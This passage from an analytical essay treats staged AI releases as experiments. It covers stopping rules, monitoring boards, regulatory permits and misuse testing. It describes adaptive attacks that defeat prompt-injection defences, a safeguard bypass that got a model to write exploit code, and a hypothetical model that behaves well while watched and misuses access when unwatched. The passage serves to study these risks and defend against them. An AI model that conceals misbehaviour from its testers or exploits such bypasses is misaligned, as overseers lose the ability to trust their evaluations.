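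As with exploratory findings, stopping on judgment risks only a delay, while continuing past a stop may expose more people to harm. A company also has commercial reasons to continue that a good monitoring board lacks. So anyone with the authority to pause a release should be able to pause it on judgment alone, but continuing past a stop should require a written record.

The record should state who made the decision, which rule they overrode, what evidence supports their explanation, and what result would prove them wrong. The decision should expire after a fixed number of sessions, so the company has to decide again. For the closed website, the product team might predict that the next 5,000 sessions will contain no more than 5 harm events, and agree to roll back if they contain more.

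An override should not reset the count. If the original events stay in the total, an unacceptable agent's chance of eventually being cleared by Wald's test remains about 10%, even if the company overrides every stop. If the count restarts after each stop, the agent gets a new 10% chance every time, so its total chance of clearance rises to 19% after two attempts and 27% after three.

### Testing after full release

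The risk continues after everyone has the agent, because websites change, users find new tasks, and the company updates other parts of the service. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. They propose treating monitoring as a continuing test of whether performance has fallen by more than a set margin. Their proposal covers systems that make predictions, such as diagnoses, rather than language models, but the principle applies to both.

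The company shouldn't just keep adding to its old total, because a long good record would hide a recent rise, just as pooling two models' results can hide a worse model. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by limiting how much credit a good record can earn. For the browser agent it works as follows:

1. Start the score at zero.
2. Add 1 point for each harm event.
3. Subtract 0.000721 points for each session, but never let the score fall below zero.
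4. Pause and investigate if the score reaches 10.

The numbers come from Wald's test, which has the same slope. If the harm rate stays at 5 per 10,000, the chart gives a false alarm less than once in six million sessions on average. If the rate rises to 10 per 10,000, it gives an alarm after about 30,000 sessions. A popular agent might handle that many in an hour, but the chart can count only sessions that somebody has checked. If the company checks 2,000 randomly chosen sessions a day, it would need about 15 days to notice that the rate had doubled.

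## Deciding who may open the next stage

Somebody still has to apply the stopping rules. At 10,000 sessions, Wald's test stops the browser agent if there have been 12 harm events but lets it continue if there have been 11, so the outcome can depend on whether one misdirected message meets the written definition. A product manager who has promised a launch date will be tempted to decide that it doesn't. Even an honest manager could do this, because there are often good reasons to doubt a grader, wait another day for data or treat several events as one accident. A company can reduce this conflict of interest by giving the interim data, and the power to act on them, to people who gain nothing from the launch.

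### Monitoring boards in drug trials

Drug companies have the same conflict. In large trials they usually hand the interim results to a monitoring board, a small group that includes at least one statistician and doctors who know the disease. Members should have no significant financial stake in the drug. Before the first review, the board and the company agree on a charter that sets out how often the board meets, what reports it receives, which stopping rules it uses and how it handles members' conflicts of interest.

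The board's meetings typically have an open session, where the company and the investigators can discuss recruitment and the quality of the data, and a closed session. In the closed session, the board sees the results for each treatment group, which a statistician outside the company's trial team has prepared. The company and the treating doctors remain blinded, meaning they don't know which group is doing better. If they knew, they might recruit different patients or find reasons to change the plan.

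The board then recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. In most trials the company makes the final decision, but if it ignored a warning, it would have to explain why to regulators and ethics committees.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why someone must see the results by group. In the 1980s, doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often precede sudden death. Investigators randomly gave either a drug or a placebo to patients whose heartbeats had already responded well to the drugs. In April 1989, they stopped this part of the trial on the board's advice. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the difference, since some heart patients die whatever the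 treatment. The drugs had also done well on the measure doctors could easily observe, much as GPT-4o did on thumbs-up ratings.

Real trials suggest how much stopping early can exaggerate a benefit. In 2010, Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but had not stopped early. The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the others. If completed trials found that a drug cut deaths by 20%, trials that stopped early would typically report a cut of about 43%. Critics replied that this comparison overstates the bias, because trials with lucky early results had been stopped and so were missing from the completed group. Even so, stopping early leaves less time for side effects to appear.

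### A board for the browser agent

The invented browser-agent company sets up a board of five people, three from outside and two employees who don't report to the head of product. The company pays the outsiders a fixed fee and gives them no shares. It can't dismiss a member during a release, so that it can't get rid of a board that votes against it.

An analyst outside the product team prepares the harm counts for each version. Engineers need to read failed sessions to repair the agent, so the company can't blind them as thoroughly as a drug company blinds doctors. But they don't need to see the running totals for the two groups. The board can also open the raw logs itself, so it doesn't depend on the product team's slides.

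The charter gives the board different powers in each direction:

- Any two members can order a pause.
- A majority can order a rollback.
- A majority must agree before the next stage opens, and it can't approve an agent that has failed a predeclared test.
- Only the board can authorise the company to continue past a stop.

Such a board can correct for a product team's optimism. It is weaker against company leaders who are determined to launch because, unlike an outside regulator, it works under a charter that those leaders wrote and can rewrite for the next release.

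### California's permits for driverless cars

California requires companies to get permission from two agencies before selling rides in driverless cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers in them. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced updated road rules on 28 April 2026. The table shows the steps for an ordinary car.

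| Step | Agency | What the company may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Test on public roads with a trained driver, without charging fares | Tests under controlled conditions, $5 million of insurance and a safety case |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Test with nobody in the driver's seat, without charging fares | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver |
| Deployment | DMV | Operate outside a testing programme | 50,000 miles of driverless testing, an updated safety case and records of crashes and failures |
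| Passenger pilot | Utilities commission | Carry members of the public free of charge | A DMV permit and a passenger carrier's permit |
| Passenger deployment | Utilities commission | Charge fares | A DMV deployment permit and, without a driver, a passenger safety plan |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, a driverless car needs a total of 100,000 miles or more before deployment, and a heavy truck needs at least a million. A company can get passenger permits before it completes the whole DMV sequence. Awan (2026) reported that in May 2026 the robotaxi company Nuro could test without a driver and carry passengers with one, but could not yet charge for rides.

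In California, companies with a permit to deploy autonomous vehicles must send the DMV quarterly reports of their mileage and of each time a car got stuck in a traffic lane and somebody had to retrieve or drive it. They must report crashes on the federal government's timetable and forward any police notice of a traffic violation within 72 hours. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department can respond to a problem by reducing the fleet's size, area or hours, or by requiring a driver in the car again. It can do this immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. To get a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing that it has dealt with the cause.

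A company must also apply again before making any of seven kinds of change, including driving in a new area, on a new type of road, at different hours or more than 15 miles per hour faster. For ordinary cars, the application requires another 25,000 miles of testing. A new version of the driving software isn't on the list, although it could change the car's behaviour more than an extra hour of operation would. The browser-agent company's rule is stricter because it returns a release to stage 1 when the model weights change.

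Because the two agencies have separate responsibilities, an objection can go unheard. In early 2026, San Diego's public transport authority protested Waymo's planned expansion, partly because stalled cars might block streets or trolley tracks. The California Public Utilities Commission dismissed the protest in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) because its staff could consider only whether the passenger safety plan met the commission's requirements. The DMV was responsible for road safety, and it had approved the expansion the previous November. Murga's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) reports that three months later, local officials were again calling for more control after a ban on Waymo's use of California freeways and an incident at a San Diego trolley station.

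### The suspension of Cruise

The California Public Utilities Commission authorised driverless passenger services by Waymo and by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, on 10 August 2023, according to the commission's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026). California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 75 days later.

On the night of 2 October, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

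The DMV met Cruise the next day. According to the department, Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention the second movement. The DMV learned about that movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. It said the omission had hindered its ability to assess the cars and had put the public at risk.

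Cruise replied that it had shown the DMV the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later reported that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that connection problems had interrupted it and nobody had pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal regulators, and in December General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work.

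The DMV suspended Cruise's permit quickly once it had the facts, but it got those facts from elsewhere. The 2026 rules still let the department suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information. They also require each car to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. That minimum would not cover what a car does after the collision, which was the disputed part of the Cruise recording. The DMV can demand more video, but it first has to suspect that there is something to see. The browser agent's board avoids some of this problem because it can access the logs directly.

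### Do permits test hypotheses?

California's mileage requirements mostly measure how far the cars have driven. The rules set no maximum number of crashes for the 50,000 miles, and the DMV approves a deployment if it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk". The department sees reports of crashes, sudden braking and other failures as well as mileage, but nobody has to say beforehand which result would count against the car.

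Even 50,000 miles without an injury crash would be weak evidence that a car is safe. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the car's rate would be 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate. A car that had injury crashes ten times as often as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of completing the distance without one. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than human drivers, a company would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash.

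The permits still prevent a company from going straight from a test track to a paid service, and they give the regulator regular data and a way to limit damage. The DMV could turn the last gate into an experiment by asking each applicant to predeclare a maximum crash rate, a comparison group and the mileage needed to test the claim. Since few companies could drive 800,000 miles before deployment, the test would have to continue through the first part of the paid service, with a cap on fleet size until the company passed.

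### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. The system can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled drugs.

Human review was to decrease in steps over the 12-month pilot. According to Healthesystems, physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. A third phase follows. Medical Economics (2026) instead describes the first threshold as 250 decisions in each class of drug, which would mean many more checks in total.

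Before the launch, Doctronic's data showed that its system agreed with doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). In the first five months of live use, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, TechTarget reported. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The two agreement rates may not measure quite the same thing, but the difference is a good reason to check a company's own figures in live use.

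Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews in those five months, although the state has begun an independent review. A disagreement also does not necessarily mean harm. In the early months, Doctronic rated every disagreement it reported as "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower, and neither the company nor the public reported a serious incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

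If each of the next 1,000 patients makes one request, and the approval rate and 91% agreement rate stay the same, the system will approve about 720 renewals, and a physician will disagree with about 65 of them only after the pharmacy has received the order. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the disagreements are. The published thresholds between phases are numbers of patients or decisions, not error rates, so reaching them would not show that the error rate is low enough. Even 250 decisions without a dangerous error would leave an upper bound of 1.2% on the rate of dangerous errors.

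Utah has been more cautious in practice than the thresholds required. The pilot was still in its first phase after five months, and the state can order changes if it sees new risks. But the state was less careful about whom it consulted. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians who oversee the state's medical licensing felt "blindsided" by the programme.

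### Real-world tests under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring an experimental protocol. Article 60 applies when a developer wants to test a high-risk system, such as one for hiring, credit scoring or education, on real people before putting it on the market. The developer must write a plan that sets out the test's aims, methods, population, area, duration and monitoring, and submit it to the national authority that supervises the market. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.

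A test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it once by another six if it explains why. Participants must give informed consent before taking part, and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The consent requirement has an exception for law enforcement, where asking for consent could make a test impossible. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the developer must fix the problem immediately or suspend the test.

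These rules have applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties on high-risk systems, but not the rules for real-world tests, until December 2027 at the latest.

The Act requires a developer to state what it is testing and how, which California's permits do not. But it doesn't require a numerical limit on harm, so a developer could meet its conditions without defining what result would count as failure. The browser agent would probably fall outside Article 60, because ordinary shopping and booking are not among the listed high-risk uses. A developer could still adopt the requirement that decisions be reversible, which would rule out testing non-refundable purchases unless the company promised to cover the loss.

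### The previews of June 2026

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers that the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI did not name them. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 to "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had taken Mythos 5 and a second model, Fable 5, offline because an order barred foreign nationals from using them.

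O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports no published criteria for choosing the customers or for ending the restrictions. An executive order earlier that month had allowed the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary, and officials were still working out the procedure. The decision to widen access now depended on an outside judgment with no stated standard, whatever safeguards the companies had declared.

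Anthropic had presented Fable as a safer version of Mythos, yet the government cleared Mythos first and Fable stayed offline. That order may have been justified, because a small group of vetted defenders is easier to supervise than the general public. But without criteria, nobody outside the government could tell whether it had applied a consistent rule. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, examined an analysis of Fable and found no risks beyond those other public models already posed. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight."

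The government had shown that it could stop a frontier release within days, which no monitoring board or evaluator had done. But it had not turned the previews into experiments, because nobody had said what results from customers' use would be required before access could widen.

### Outsiders who can look but not block

Private evaluators have so far had access to models but no control over their deployment. OpenAI says that outside groups have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4, and describes this work as a supplement to its own evaluations (OpenAI). These groups may also depend heavily on the company they are judging. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies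 shared their most capable internal models and decided which confidential information METR could publish. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have given it access and free use of their models, and it could not do the same work if they stopped.

Two arrangements announced in autumn 2026 gave outside assessors a stronger position. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the staff's reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI agreed terms with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Both arrangements let assessors find and report a problem, which would have helped in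 a case like Cruise's, but neither lets them keep a stage closed. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for a government that can penalise the bank.

Anthropic has suggested government oversight in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. But the bill Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, was much weaker. Under that bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. OpenAI has proposed a system in which evaluators could not block a release.

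| Outsider | Can it keep the next stage closed? | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trial monitoring board | Usually it can only advise | The trial's protocol and the board's charter |
| California DMV | Yes | No "unreasonable risk" |
| Utah's AI policy office | It can require changes to the pilot | Numbers of reviewed cases, plus the office's judgment |
| National authority under the EU AI Act | Yes, if it objects in time | The Act's conditions for a test |
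| US government, June 2026 | Yes, in practice | O'Brien reports none |
| Embedded assessors at AI companies | No | The scope agreed with each company |

### The case for a power of approval

A company can easily ignore an adviser's warning if it can keep the warning private or explain it away. If someone must approve the next stage, the company has to persuade them before more people face the risk. The case for requiring approval is strongest where the harm would fall mainly on outsiders, or where nobody could undo it, since the company would then suffer only part of the harm from a mistake. Requiring approval also helps a careful company, which would otherwise lose customers to a rival that skipped the test.

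The most obvious drawback is delay. Waymo waited more than six months, from January to August 2026, for the utilities commission to approve its latest expansion. Its two previous expansions had taken the commission's staff about six and eight weeks. Delay can cause harm as well as prevent it. Suppose people use the browser agent for a million sessions a month. If the new agent would cut harm events from 5 to 3 per 10,000 sessions, each month's delay causes 200 harm events that it would have prevented. If it would raise the rate to 10, each month's delay prevents 500. An approver blamed only for bad releases will give too little weight to the harm that delay causes.

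Regulators can also come to depend on the companies they supervise. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional inquiry found that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA's oversight had been grossly inadequate. A company's opponents can put pressure on regulators too. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that California issued its first permits for testing driverless trucks days after the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to overturn the new rules.

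A shortage of expertise may be the hardest problem for AI regulators, because the people who best understand a new model usually work for its developer. California's DMV can consult outside experts about a safety case, and AI regulators would need to do the same. Their task is easier if the company has predeclared its hypotheses. An official needs deep knowledge of a system to judge whether its risk is "unreasonable", but can check whether the upper bound on its harm rate is below 10 per 10,000 sessions with access to the logs, a sample of sessions to regrade and a competent statistician. Choosing the limit is the difficult part, but the regulator can do that in public before the release, when it can consult experts without holding up a launch.

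A fixed deadline would limit delay, provided the law also specifies what happens if the approver misses it. The EU's rule that silence counts as consent suits a test whose effects people can reverse. A stage that could cause irreversible harm should stay closed after a missed deadline, and the approver should have to publish its reasons for taking longer. The browser agent needs no government approval for its first live stages, because the company's own board can supervise them and the company can refund most losses. A model that could help an attacker damage a power grid needs an approver that the developer can't overrule.

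## Recognising harms that a limited release cannot reveal

Suppose the browser agent meets both hypotheses and the board opens every stage. The company then has good evidence that the agent rarely makes costly mistakes when it works for honest, consenting users over a few weeks. It has much less evidence about how criminals would use the agent or how relying on it for years would affect people.

Some gaps of this kind are easy to close. Suppose 10% of eventual users have trouble reading the confirmation screens and have a harm rate of 40 per 10,000 sessions, while everyone else has a rate of 4. The overall rate after release will be 7.6. If only 1% of the trial's users belong to the first group, the trial's rate will be about 4.4. The company can correct for this by measuring each group separately and weighting the rates by each group's share of eventual users, as long as it has enough sessions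 from the smaller group.

This correction fails if a group is missing from the trial altogether. If that group will account for 2% of sessions after wider release, the trial can't rule out that all of those sessions will involve harm, which would add almost 200 harm events per 10,000 sessions to the overall rate.

### Attackers who stay away, then adapt

A developer chooses its preview partners because it trusts them, so a preview without incidents is weak evidence about misuse. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave only a handful of organisations access to its first Mythos-class model. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards for general use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards for a bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that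 unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour (SecurityWeek).

Fable was released on 9 June. On 12 June the US government imposed the export controls that took it offline, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. They had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor bypass, because every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

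The preview could not have revealed this, because the partners had little reason to attack safeguards meant for the public. The bounty result doesn't conflict with Amazon's finding, since a narrow bypass is not a universal one. But nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass had to be to justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A release plan could set a limit for each score in advance.

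Counting misuse after release is also difficult. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that figure includes only offenders the company detected. Even with a complete log, reviewers may be unable to tell whether a session was misuse. As Anthropic points out in its rules for Fable, an authorised test of a company's defences can involve the same steps as a real break-in. The two differ in who carries out the steps and with whose permission.

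Even an accurate attack success rate may stop holding once attackers adapt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally published with attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences are meant to stop instructions planted in a web page or message from hijacking an agent. Fixed attacks on these two succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adapted attacks more than 95%. A browser-agent company that relied on the 1% figure would underestimate the success rate of adapted attacks almost a hundredfold.

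### A separate test for misuse

The company's paid attacks on the agent need their own hypothesis. The company first has to list the kinds of misuse it wants to test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says most organisations do not do this systematically. Published cases are a good starting point for this list. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations in seven areas, including surveillance, scams and fraud.

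An earlier Anthropic bounty shows how to make such a test precise. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company gave outside testers ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explained how its safeguards worked, and asked for one technique that would get detailed answers to all ten. The safeguards withstood an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts, but they refused about 44% of traffic to Anthropic's chatbot. A misuse hypothesis therefore also needs a limit on wrongly refused requests, or a developer could pass by refusing almost everything. The follow-up study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), adds a written threshold for attackers, counting an answer as a success if it scores at least half as high as the unprotected model's answer.

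The invented company adds Hypothesis C, about planted instructions. Under this hypothesis, testers given 2,000 paid hours will not find a reusable way to make the agent send money to an attacker, and the safeguards will wrongly block fewer than 1% of ordinary sessions. The testers use dummy accounts and know how the safeguards work. A method counts as reusable if it succeeds on at least three of ten test websites. The company must pass this test before stage 4.

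The agent could pass and still be open to many attacks. By the rule of three, finding nothing in 2,000 hours is compatible with a rate of about one discovery every 670 hours. At that rate, attackers who spend 100,000 hours on the agent after its release could make about 150 discoveries, and more if they are better than the testers or share what they learn. The bounty should therefore continue after release.

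Testing more attackers doesn't fully solve the problem. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* estimates that it would take about 3,000 attempts, at roughly $1 million each, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 well-funded groups could get a dangerous capability out of a model. The total cost would be $3 billion. Even then, the result would hold only if the groups worked independently, because once one group publishes a reusable method, the other 999 only have to copy it. The effort needed to find such a method is therefore more informative than the share of attackers who succeed.

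### Harms that take months or years

A short trial can miss harm that builds up with use. Suppose 0.2% of an AI system's users become dependent on it each month and remain so. At the end of a one-month trial, 0.2% of users would be dependent, but after two years about 4.7% would be.

Studies of chatbot users have mostly lasted weeks. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two styles of voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so a person who was becoming lonelier for other reasons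 may have talked more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a small average fall in loneliness came from the chatbot or from something else, such as the time of year.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews earlier work, including a three-week study in which people's attraction to a chatbot declined over seven short conversations. Another study followed 28 new users of the companion app Replika for 12 weeks. These studies suggest that three or four weeks can be enough to detect changes in how people feel about a chatbot or how lonely they say they are. They are little help in predicting the effects after a year, which could be larger or smaller than the early results suggest, because some people lose interest while others become more attached.

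Loss of skill is hard to notice because it shows only when people have to work without the system. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish clinics that had started using AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found such growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI in the three months after. This is a before-and-after comparison, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

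The browser-agent company could measure both harms by keeping a small control group for a year and surveying both groups every three months. It could also count the mistakes that volunteers from each group make when they book a trip by themselves. In the meantime, long-standing users of the old agent can provide some evidence, though people who disliked it will have left.

### Harm to people who never use the product

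A trial that collects data only from an AI system's users will miss harm to outsiders. Drugs can also harm outsiders, since overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that can infect anyone, but AI systems can affect them much faster. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* overlooks antibiotics when it claims that drugs have little or no history of harming people other than patients.

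Suppose 1,000 people in a town want one of 100 restaurant tables, and the browser agent always books faster than a person can.

| Share of people using the agent | Chance of a table with the agent | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| 1% | 100% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Everyone | 10% | – |

In a trial on 1% of people, a restaurant-booking agent looks like a great success, and hardly anyone else notices a difference. At 50%, people without the agent can't get a table. Once everyone uses it, users are no better off than before they had it. Multiplying the trial's results by 100 would not predict these effects, because each user's benefit depends on how many others have the agent.

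The company could instead release the agent to everyone in some randomly chosen towns and compare all residents, including those who don't use it, with residents of other towns. That takes many towns and data from people who aren't customers. Effects that spread across the whole country, such as job losses at travel agencies, would still reach the comparison towns, so the company has to rely on economic studies and on monitoring as the release grows to detect them.

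### Models that behave differently when watched

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a test unrepresentative even if its users are typical. Real use gives a model fewer clues than a laboratory test does, but it may still notice that it is in an early stage of deployment, for example because staff approve each of its actions.

The trial cannot put an upper limit on the resulting error. Suppose an agent misuses its access in 1% of the sessions it predicts nobody will check. If it makes that prediction for one session in 1,000 during the trial and for half of all sessions after release, its misuse rate rises from 0.1 to 50 per 10,000 sessions, a 500-fold increase.

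A clean trial is good evidence against ordinary faults and misbehaviour that a model doesn't try to hide, but it is no evidence against a model that would reliably behave well until the trial was over. If the company thought beforehand that there was a 2% chance it had built such a model, a pass gives it no reason to lower that estimate, since such a model would pass just as a harmless one would. A failed trial is informative whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

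The company can reduce this problem by monitoring the agent in the same way after release, so that the agent has no unwatched period to wait for. The company can also look for signs of the problem in the model's reasoning. In its training guidelines, OpenAI asks researchers to track whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour, according to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. But a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. The most dependable protection is therefore a limit that holds whatever the model intends, such as a payment system that blocks large transfers.

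### When the first event is the disaster

Stopping rules work for unrequested purchases because the first dozen do limited damage and the company can then act to prevent more, but they are useless if the first event is a catastrophe. A trial of 300,000 sessions would also have a 97% chance of missing a disaster that occurs once in 10 million sessions, even though a service with a billion sessions a year should expect about 100 such disasters annually.

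Publishing a model's weights creates a similar problem even if the harm develops slowly, because the developer can't recall the copies. In both cases the developer needs a convincing argument for safety before exposure begins. A safety case is meant to provide one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough, and counts publishing the weights as a form of deployment.

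For the browser agent, the nearest thing to a disaster is an attack that hijacks many users' agents at once. The company's safety case claims that no such attack could take more than $3 million. This rests on three further claims, with invented figures:

| Claim | Main evidence | What trial data can add |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system refuses to pay more than $200 per session unless the user approves it on another device | Code review and attempts to break the limit | Whether ordinary sessions ever exceed the limit |
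| The company can detect an attack and cut off all payments within 30 minutes | Unannounced drills, including at night | Response times to real alarms |
| The service never runs more than 500 sessions a minute | A technical cap and load tests | Traffic at the busiest times |

If all three claims hold, an attack can reach at most 500 × 30 = 15,000 sessions and take up to $200 from each, for a maximum loss of $3 million. Calculating this limit doesn't require an estimate of how often attacks will happen. Trial data alone can't establish the limit, because a million payments below $200 don't show that the system would refuse one of $5,000.

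A safety case for publishing weights is much harder to make, because there is no payment system between the model and the world and nobody can cut it off. The developer also has to assume that some people will remove the safeguards and train the model further. A hosted trial with safeguards in place therefore provides little evidence about the main danger. Better evidence would come from skilled testers who remove the safeguards, retrain the model and try to make it cause serious harm. If they succeed, the developer should keep the weights private.

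A safety case can also be wrong, and a developer may not find out until the disaster happens. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Its guidelines concern training runs, but they include a check that would also suit releases. Another member of the team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, the training team has to respond, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. This makes a weak argument easier to catch, but it does not replace measuring the harm where a developer can do so safely.

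### Whether a passed trial gives false assurance

A successful trial could make a release more dangerous if people take it as proof of general safety. Suppose ordinary mistakes account for 20% of the browser agent's expected losses and fraud for 80%. A trial that helps the company halve its losses from mistakes reduces total losses by 10%. But if the company then feels safe enough to cut its budget for fraud testing, and fraud losses rise by a quarter, total losses will be 10% higher than before the trial.

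*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* argues that AI developers often apply safety results well beyond the conditions they tested. Developers also control what the public learns. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying of the company's safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

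A protocol can state what it does not cover. The browser-agent company could announce that the agent "stayed within its limit on unrequested actions among consenting users over six weeks", and add that the trial did not test fraud or long-term dependence. A board that reads the protocol can avoid concluding that the trial ruled out those harms, but customers are more likely to hear only that the agent passed its safety trial.

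The reply is much stronger if each exclusion restricts the release. The trial doesn't cover fraud, so the agent has to pass Hypothesis C before stage 4. Nobody has tested the agent's effects over a year, so the company has to keep its control group and publish the results. The trial can't rule out a mass hijacking, so the $200 limit stays, however good the agent's record. For each restriction, the protocol names the person responsible and the evidence that would allow the company to lift it.

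No protocol can list a harm that nobody has imagined, so some false assurance will remain. That is a reason to keep reading randomly chosen sessions and to keep the old version ready for a rollback. Skipping the trial would not solve the problem, because the company could still call its product safe and outsiders would have even less evidence to challenge that claim.

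## What frontier labs do now and what they would have to change

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released models in stages during 2025 and 2026, and they published a good deal about their reasons. They usually explained what worried them and who would get early access, but rarely said which result would stop them from moving to the next stage.

### Five releases compared

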